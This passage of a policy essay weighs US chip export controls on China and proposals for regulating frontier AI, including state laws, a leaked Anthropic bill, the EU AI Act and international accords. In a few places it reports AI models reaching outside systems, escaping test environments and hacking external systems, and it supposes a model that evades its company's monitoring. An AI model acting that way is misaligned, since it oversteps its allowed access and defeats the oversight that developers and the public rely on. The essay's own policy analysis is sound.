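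Anthropic and many China hawks add an argument about timing. According to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a 2 December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, they believe America has limited time to use its lead in compute, because full recursive self-improvement may be only months away. They also want the controls for safety, because they think America can slow down only if China does too.

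McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more concerned with enforcement. He thinks the hearings showed the risk of relying on companies to police their own customers. He also points out that sellers still don't need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

### The case for selling them

People can support selling chips to China and still think AI is important. According to Rhodium Group, Huang regards recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. He argues that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, while sales would keep its companies dependent on American compute. That dependence would also give the seller leverage later.

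Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the controls more completely. He calls AI an information system whose uses are overwhelmingly civilian, and says better chips don't give a country dominance. He argues that American firms lead because they compete in open markets around the world, and that protecting them from competition will weaken them. He compares the controls to American restrictions on cryptography in the 1990s. Business and civil society forced the government to back down, and he credits that retreat with a safer internet and a strong American industry.

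The comparison with encryption software is of limited help because chips are easier to control. Anyone with a copy of the software could make another for free, so the restrictions were almost impossible to enforce. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on machines from one company. But Mueller is right that controls on chips tend to spread. The US government began by regulating sales, found that it had to regulate the renting of computers abroad, and now regulates companies in countries with which it has no dispute.

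ICLE warns that export controls could create a danger that grows over time. The controls might reduce China's dependence on chips from Taiwan while the United States still depended on them heavily. Chinese leaders might then calculate that a war over Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China. This risk is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that changing Chinese supply chains counts as a success for the controls.

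### Premises that events have weakened

The events of 2026 have damaged arguments on both sides. Brookings' claim that AI progress had hit a wall, the main premise of its case for loosening the controls, failed within weeks. Nine months before the remote-access rule, Brookings had also considered it clear that the controls would loosen further. Someone who expects AI to level off in 2028 could still use its conditional argument.

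Brookings also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips, as evidence that controls don't achieve much. But Zhipu and Moonshot reportedly fear that the November rule will delay their next models, which suggests that Chinese labs still need American hardware. Both companies have a reason to complain loudly about the rule, but neither would gain much by telling investors that it was about to fall behind.

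Huang's argument about dependence has a different weakness, since China will stay dependent on American chips only if Beijing allows it. Beijing has been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips, as Mueller himself notes, and when it approved H200 imports, it attached conditions to protect its drive for self-reliance. In May 2024 it launched a $47 billion fund for its chip industry. Sullivan says Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a national priority before anyone in Washington considered these controls. The controls may still have made the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to cooperate with it.

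The case for tightening controls also has weaknesses. After four years of controls, Chinese models are only months behind, so a large advantage in chips has produced a fairly small one in models. Amodei supported strict controls partly because extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and 2026 is nearly over. The acceleration in AI research makes that forecast look better than it did a year ago, but a government that had based its policy on the 2026 date would by now need another reason for it.

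Labenz compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that critics tend to say both that the controls provoke China and that they don't work, and he saw a tension between the two claims. Both can be true, because a control might hurt China badly for five years and then stop working. It would have served its purpose if powerful AI arrived within those five years, but otherwise its main effect would have been to antagonize China.

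### How likely powerful AI has to be

A simple rule shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that powerful AI is near. If it is, the controls bring a benefit *B*. If it isn't, they impose a cost *C* in lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry. The controls are worth having on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p > C ÷ (B + C)*

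The threshold is 20% if B is four times C, 50% if the two are equal, and 10% if B is nine times C. Someone who gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving in the next few years, as 80,000 Hours roughly does, should support controls if B is more than 1.5 times C. At a 10% chance, B would have to be more than nine times C. Nobody has measured B or C, so people who seem to disagree about forecasts may actually disagree about how bad it would be for China to catch up.

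Smuggling probably raises the probability needed to justify the controls, but only somewhat. If half the banned chips get through, the benefit falls by perhaps half. Some of the harm falls too, because smuggled Nvidia chips take sales from Huawei. If both fell by half, the threshold would stay at 20% and the policy would matter less. But the harm probably falls by less than half, since Beijing will build its own industry as long as it fears being cut off.

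### Too late or beside the point

The rule depends on controls working immediately, so it leaves out an argument against chip policy that applies to both short and long timelines. If AI takes off before 2028, new factories and power stations will come too late to affect who has the chips. If AI develops gradually, the countries that use it best will benefit most, just as countries that used oil in their factories gained more than many of those that produced it. Chips will then go wherever they earn the most money, and smugglers will willingly pay the extra cost that a ban imposes.

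The argument needs two corrections. First, it lumps export controls together with building factories. A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a ban on selling chips affects Chinese models in roughly one to two years. Even sooner, it affects how many copies of existing models China can run. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer because they must first change what factories produce. China has been without ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, and the effect on its chips was clear by about 2023. A ban on further machines in December 2026 might not affect Chinese AI models until about 2031.

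The argument also needs correcting because chips are harder to trade than oil. Very few companies can make them, a buyer can't easily check a chip for hidden back doors, and large AI developers prefer computers they control to ones they rent by the hour. A country short of chips can also run fewer AI workers, so chip supply affects adoption as well as training. The argument is therefore strongest against industrial policy under short timelines and against any chip policy under very long ones. If timelines fall between these, controls could matter a great deal.

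The table applies the same rule with these delays. It assumes that a new chip control starts to affect models in 2028 and a new machine control in 2031, and that China's own industry makes both pointless after 2035. If powerful AI arrives before a control takes effect, the control does neither good nor harm. The probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Expected arrival of powerful AI | Before 2028 | 2028–30 | 2031–35 | After 2035 | Chip control pays if B is more than | Machine control pays if B is more than |
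|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly very soon | 60% | 18% | 7% | 15% | 0.6 × C | 2.1 × C |
| Spread out | 15% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 0.7 × C | 1.4 × C |
| Mostly late | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% | 2.8 × C | 4.7 × C |

For the person in the top row, a new chip control has only a 25% chance of affecting the outcome. If B is four times C, the control is worth about twice as much to the person in the middle row, whose forecasts are less alarming. So people who expect powerful AI in 2027 shouldn't be the keenest supporters of new export rules, unless the rules take effect very quickly. The remote-access rule might, because a data centre can stop renting out chips in a day. People who expect powerful AI that soon have the weakest reason to care about the MATCH Act.

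The table understates the value of machine controls. By slowing China's chip industry, they would keep chip controls working for longer, perhaps well beyond 2035. A ban on chips alone gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and all the machines they want, which is close to what critics feared in 2022.

If the greatest danger is that people lose control of AI, a very short timeline gives a further reason to doubt export controls. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might then matter most, and a fight over chips could make one harder to reach. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite, and neither claim has been properly tested.

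### How many chips get through

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the export controls. That is over one and a half times the estimated power of the computers in the Colossus 2 data centre.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a server made in Taiwan and sold through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Many such servers are legal, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But the servers China imports through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers are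 that expensive. They put the trade visible in public figures at about $11 billion in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers, so most readers can check the trade statistics but not the 1.5-gigawatt estimate.

Megaspeed's history shows how easily a buyer could get round the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped companies headquartered in China from buying advanced chips anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a new Singapore firm took over Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider within four days, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites. Megaspeed had no experience of running data centres and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese company Alibaba had committed to using its services, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise the money for billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence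 to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but some of Nvidia's other customers may have kept supplying it. Huang told the senators he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and said he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. McGuire's main complaint is that the hearing never established how many chips were involved. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted firms on 23 November.

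Opponents of controls can cite all this as proof that controls fail, while supporters can cite it as proof that nobody had enforced them. It does show that the controls made chips scarce in China, since nobody would build such elaborate routes to get something they could buy from Huawei. The reaction to the November rule also suggests that enforcement can work. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, banks put loans for related projects on hold, and data centres with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips. These early reports cover only a few weeks of close scrutiny, and smugglers have had little time to find other routes.

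### What stricter rules would add

Rhodium Group has tried to estimate how much American policy could matter. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent or smuggle. In its lenient scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets its companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The last column of the table converts the difference in computing power into months, assuming that computing power grows fourfold a year.

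| | US advantage under lenient rules | US advantage under strict rules | Extra lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 5 months |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 11 months |
| 2030, if it grows fast | 3 times | 5 times | 4 months |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. This implies that around half the compute Chinese firms would otherwise have that year depends on routes Washington could close. The gain in model capability would probably be less than the last column suggests, because Chinese labs have made up for much of their chip shortage in the past. But if compute were growing only 1.5-fold a year by 2030, China would need far longer to close the same gap, and the two figures for 2030 would be about 36 and 15 months.

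The scenarios also allow a rough test of Huang's and Mueller's argument. Suppose they are entirely right that lenient rules keep Chinese chip production slow and strict rules make it grow fast. America would have a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy, but the strict rules would give it a larger advantage in 2027 and a faster-growing rival after 2030. Even on the critics' assumptions, then, someone who thinks the decisive years are 2027 to 2029 should choose the strict rules, while someone who thinks the 2030s will matter more should choose the lenient ones. If Sullivan is right that Beijing would build its own industry regardless, the strict rules do better in every row of the table.

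According to Rhodium Group, the central question in the debate is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or its effects would spread gradually. It describes every side as choosing to give something up and playing down the loss. Beijing gives up American chips to become self-reliant, the hawks give up Chinese revenue and some speed at the frontier, and the doves give up control in the hope of gaining leverage.

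It predicts that Washington will not fully commit to either path, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. That could be worse than either path, since China would continue its drive for self-reliance, as it would under strict rules, while still obtaining many American chips.

### Reasons that don't depend on timelines

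Some people would hold the same view of chip exports whatever they thought about superintelligence. An American commander who worries about an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 doesn't want Chinese forces to have better chips for targeting and codebreaking that year, even if AI never gets much better than it is now. Someone who objects to mass surveillance may not want American companies to supply the computers for it. And while chips are scarce, an American customer might have bought any chip that Nvidia sells to China, which is why the H200 rule protects American orders.

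There are equally ordinary reasons to sell. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and since January the US government has stood to earn money from them too. China can retaliate against controls, as it did in earlier trade disputes when it cut off processed rare earths and magnets that foreign manufacturers need. Controls on chipmaking machines also require help from allies whose companies bear much of the cost. Chinese customers accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, so the Dutch government has more to lose from the MATCH Act than most of the members of Congress who will vote on it.

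Forecasts of commercial damage from export controls need checking as much as forecasts about AI. ICLE reports that American makers of chip equipment warned of a "death spiral" when the controls began, but that their business did very well over the next two years. One likely reason is that Chinese factories hurried to buy whatever machines they still could. If so, China spent those years stocking up on equipment for the 2030s.

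## How the disagreement shapes positions on AI regulation

An export rule covers a product that officials can count, but a rule for the companies that build AI has to define which models are dangerous, and nobody may know that until the models exist. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on unpaved roads.

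There may be a period when legislators know enough about AI to write good rules and can still enforce them. That period could last for decades if AI changes the world gradually, but it might last a few months or never come if AI systems start to do AI research on their own in 2027. People who disagree about timelines therefore want different laws partly because they expect to have different amounts of time to learn.

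### Preparing for harm instead of restricting models

Those who expect gradual change think policymakers will have time to respond. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

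*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recommends defenses against hacking and biological attacks. For hacking, it recommends rewards for people who report software flaws, and AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. For biological attacks, it recommends that sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders and that governments track dangerous materials. Rules for particular uses, such as medical software or lending, fit the same approach, because a regulator can learn from real cases in one field without restricting the others.

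In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but thinks the risks of AI justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't themselves doing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licence for releasing models would usually meet at least two of these criteria. They also expect such a licence to lead to further restrictions. Rivals can match frontier models within months, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, and then online access to closed ones. The next powerful digital technology would bring demands for the same restrictions, and a response to one danger would become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

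Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for misuse of models that many people can already get, but it has two weaknesses. First, they compare these models to automated tools that have found software flaws at a superhuman rate for years without any emergency laws. Those tools mostly left people to turn a flaw into an attack, while Claude Mythos Preview can do that by itself. Second, resilience is slow because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the American government isn't known for being good at this. If defenders need two years and open-weight models will have a dangerous skill in four months, even a short restriction has some value. They partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

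### Few rules and tight security

People who want America to lead in AI think the worst early mistake would be a rule that slows American companies while China carries on. They tend to favour a small number of rules that are the same in every state, and strong protection against theft. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy conclusions on the view that AI is a normal technology. The forum writer oliviahelens thinks those conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is *not* normal and America therefore can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

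This answer to the dilemma assumes that a government can regulate later, from a position of strength. But people who expect a decisive moment within a few years rarely explain when "later" would be. If the lead is most valuable during an intelligence explosion, a government that intends to use it for safety would have to pass a law beforehand allowing it to slow its own companies.

### Building the brakes before deciding to use them

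The most radical proposal from those who want to slow AI development is an "Off Switch". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, asks governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere on demand, including ways to monitor specialised chips. Building the switch would be slow, but governments could start before they know how great the danger is and decide later whether to use it.

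The team expects that an Off Switch would be used. In its view, building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction, and it wants an international halt that might last for decades. It thinks both the present light-touch approach and an American national project carry a high risk of losing control. It doubts that resilience can make the light-touch approach safe, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. It concedes that an Off Switch would be difficult to set up and wouldn't be a complete strategy.

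The team says the *ability* to stop should be uncontroversial. But Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about permanent powers still applies, since a worldwide system for monitoring chips would give governments a great deal of control even if they never halted anything. Milder proposals, such as outside evaluators and waiting periods, require less power but also rely on the people running them to recognise the danger in time.

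### Whether an early rule is the safer mistake

Supporters of early regulation often argue that legislators can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but that a rule passed after people have lost control of AI is useless. Opponents reply that legislators seldom repeal rules. They argue that large companies adapt to a rule and then benefit from it, because start-ups can't afford the same lawyers and auditors, and that the staff of the agency enforcing it want to keep their jobs.

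There are examples of both. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions on encryption, which Mueller compares to chip controls. But terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the public accepted. In AI policy, Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on his first day back in office, and the chip diffusion rule lasted four months. But a president can cancel such measures without Congress, whereas repealing a statute requires it to act.

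A simple model shows how much repeal matters. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives before a later rule could take effect, and *H* the harm the early rule would then prevent. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a rule that nobody needed, and *q* the chance each year that legislators repeal it. An unneeded rule then lasts 1/*q* years on average, and passing it early is worthwhile if:

*p × H > (1 − p) × c ÷ q*

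The table shows how large the prevented harm has to be, as a multiple of the rule's yearly cost.

| Chance that a later rule would come too late | If repeal has a 50% chance each year | If repeal has a 5% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 times | 180 times |
| 40% | 3 times | 30 times |

Raising the chance from 10% to 40% makes the early rule six times easier to justify, while making the rule hard to repeal makes it ten times harder to justify. So two people who agree about AI could disagree about a law because only one of them trusts Congress to repeal laws that turn out badly. Anyone who counts human extinction among the harms will pass every threshold in the table, which is why complaints about entrenched rules do little to persuade the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

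In the model, the early rule is certain to work. If legislators know so little that it has only a one in four chance of working, every figure in the table quadruples. An expiry date would remove the need to trust a future legislature to repeal the law. A law that lapsed after three years would need to prevent harm worth 27 times its yearly cost at a 10% chance, or 4.5 times at 40%, but it might lapse in the year it was needed.

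### A promise without a law

The American government has so far mostly chosen to wait. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should check the monitoring again, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

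The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the signers have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. That would be a sensible way through Collingridge's dilemma if there were time for several rounds of learning, but the people involved disagree about whether there is. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

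Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems or got beyond their test environments. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee help only if executives listen to them, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to make them listen. Amodei later added that even if most companies behaved perfectly, one defector could put the public at risk.

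### State laws, and who may override them

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) give the details.

| Law | What large frontier developers must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
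| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar duties, and undergo an independent audit every year | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly collect information, which suits someone who expects to write better rules later. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum given that the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic supported several of the state laws but argued in June, in the framework that accompanied Amodei's essay on policy, that transparency alone was no longer enough. The Illinois audits will begin the year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research, though the same audits would be early on a twenty-year timeline.

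In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to bar states from passing new AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI would advance too quickly for a ban that long, and that it could leave nobody in charge of oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. 80,000 Hours gives a rough estimate of a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036, so the ban would have covered nearly all of the period in which it is most likely to arrive. The Senate dropped the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states have kept passing them.

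The case for a single national rule doesn't depend on timelines. An article in Lawfare points out that laboratories don't train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. In testimony to a House committee, Frazier argued that issues affecting the nation's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, even when it does nothing about them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Reason, prefers a federal law limited to transparency over state laws with audits, liability and criminal penalties.

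These are decent reasons for Congress to replace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, but much weaker reasons to remove state laws without a replacement. Someone who expects AI to change slowly might accept a gap of a few years while Congress deliberates. But if the decisive period ends in 2029, as others expect, the gap could last for all of it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

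The argument about preemption resumed on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

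Outside evaluators would examine the laboratories' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. But the evaluators would certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects the evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators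 or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Before blocking a model, judges would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill doesn't tell them to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

The blocking power depends on whether harm is "imminent". A court can act within days in an emergency, but it needs evidence, and Collingridge argued that good evidence of harm tends to come late. The bill would suit a world in which there are clear warning signs that a model is dangerous. It's an odd choice for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year.

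The bill also shows that an early law can do damage by being too weak. A weak federal law that cancelled the state laws would use up the political attention that a stronger one needs, as Hashim fears. Early action is therefore not always the cautious choice, contrary to the asymmetry argument. He does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and some ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

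Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's June proposals into legal language. He said it left out newer ideas, such as pacing, that the company was still working out how to write into law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

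A better defence of the court requirement than the one Anthropic offered is that a judge protects companies from an official who blocks a model for political reasons. The government had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a worrying example of state control. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concludes less charitably that Anthropic is more afraid of rules the government might enforce against it than of a government that can't enforce rules against anyone.

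### Five principles and a licence to train

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in a November essay that proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of all frontier development. The leaked bill would let evaluators certify themselves, but he now wants the government or testers it licenses to do the evaluations. He also wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, and says a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed.

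The biggest change is when the law would start to apply. In June, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs and called on governments to block the *release* of unsafe models, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the November principles, a company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could also block the training or internal use, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

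Regulating a model before its release makes little sense if AI is a normal technology, which does most of its harm after it is sold, but it makes good sense if a model's first dangerous use is to build the next one inside the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal of the same day, which gives the government no role.

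An agency could not use such a power straight away. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which would strengthen CAISI, the government's testing centre, and pair it with a national resilience strategy. The review found that the plan's obligations, though presented as a list, have to be carried out in order, and that the most important steps have unstated prerequisites. Amodei's principles have the same problem. Officials can't block a model for failing a test until somebody has agreed on the test and licensed people to run it. If agreeing on tests, licensing testers and completing a first round of testing each took a year, a law signed in early 2027 would not let officials block a model until 2030.

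Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia whom Stanton quotes, expects Trump to veto any AI bill they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate now that they have seen the consequences of inaction. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Unless Congress manages that or Trump changes his mind, new federal rules would have to wait for the next president, in January 2029. People who expect the critical period to end before then would have to rely mostly on state laws, executive orders and the companies' own promises.

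### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act shows how early legislation can rest on knowledge that soon becomes outdated. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with rules based mainly on an AI system's intended use. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which can be used for almost anything.

That chapter has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027, and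 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

Europe has thus ended up regulating frontier models before everyday uses, which is the order people with short timelines would choose. Those who expect gradual change would have more reason to want the postponed rules sooner. The delay also gives some support to the asymmetry argument, because legislators corrected a premature rule before it took effect.

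The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, matching a model that needed that much in August 2024 would take only about a ninth as much by August 2026, and the new model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, which is more useful than guessing the right number in advance. Critics said Anthropic's bill lacked this kind of flexibility.

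### Between governments

A treaty would bind rivals as well as friends, but it takes longest. The quickest and most modest international step so far came in September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement in a footnote to his essay. The hotline would be useful on any timeline, since an AI that escapes in one country could attack computers in the other within hours, and each government might suspect the other of having sent it. But a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. The American reporting laws are state laws, and they give companies 15 days to report, which is a long time when an attack could come within hours.

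On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

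Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and he plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to win support (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

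Burnham's timetable is hard to reconcile with his warning. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. If the tipping point is near, a domestic law would be quicker because it needs no other government's consent. If it isn't, waiting for other countries is reasonable, since a shared standard would spare companies from following different rules in each market.

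Even a complete success at the UN would produce a framework in late 2027, which countries would then have to implement. That is probably too late if the shortest AI timelines are right, though it would be very fast for diplomacy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after nuclear weapons were first used.

### What both camps can support

Some measures are worth having on either timeline. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams listed several in a joint article for Asterisk in November 2025. The article followed a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Both teams want companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They also want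 governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. They agree that current AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

The authors agreed partly on forecasts, which have held up poorly. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made that look too cautious. They also thought AI would probably not match top humans at nearly everything before 2029, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their dates earlier. The policies don't depend on these forecasts, because the authors chose measures they thought sensible in any plausible future. An audit, for example, is useful whether AI is about to automate AI research or hospitals will spend the next twenty years deciding which models to trust.

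Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their guide why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. They were right that there is no third view halfway between the two. But both sides want audits, each for its own reasons, so neither has to compromise to support them.

States have already enacted some of the measures both sides support. California requires safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and Illinois has added audits. The White House accord also includes outside auditors, so even an administration that dislikes regulation accepts the principle of outside auditing. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Congress had still not acted on the measures everyone agreed on.

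| Measure | If powerful AI arrives within about three years | If change takes decades | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast incident reporting | Gives early warning while people can still react | Builds a record from which to write better rules | Companies may reveal secrets or flaws |
| Independent audits | Show whether safeguards work, if they start soon | Create a profession with known standards | Weak auditors give false comfort |
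| Patching and DNA screening | Reduce harm, though many gaps will remain | Reduce harm from every source, not just AI | Cost, and slow agencies |
| Power to block training | May be the only legal brake | Could restrict useful research for years | Abuse by officials |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws | Removes the rules that exist | Spares companies a patchwork of rules | Leaves nobody in charge |

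The joint article does not address the last two rows. It takes no position on licences, speed limits, treaties or preemption, which are the measures the camps fight over. Its agreement on audits also doesn't extend to what should happen when an audit finds a problem. Suppose that in 2028 an auditor in Illinois reports that a new model can evade its company's monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the finding made public and defenders warned. Amodei would want an agency to have the power to stop the company from using the model, and the White House accord would leave that decision to the company's board.
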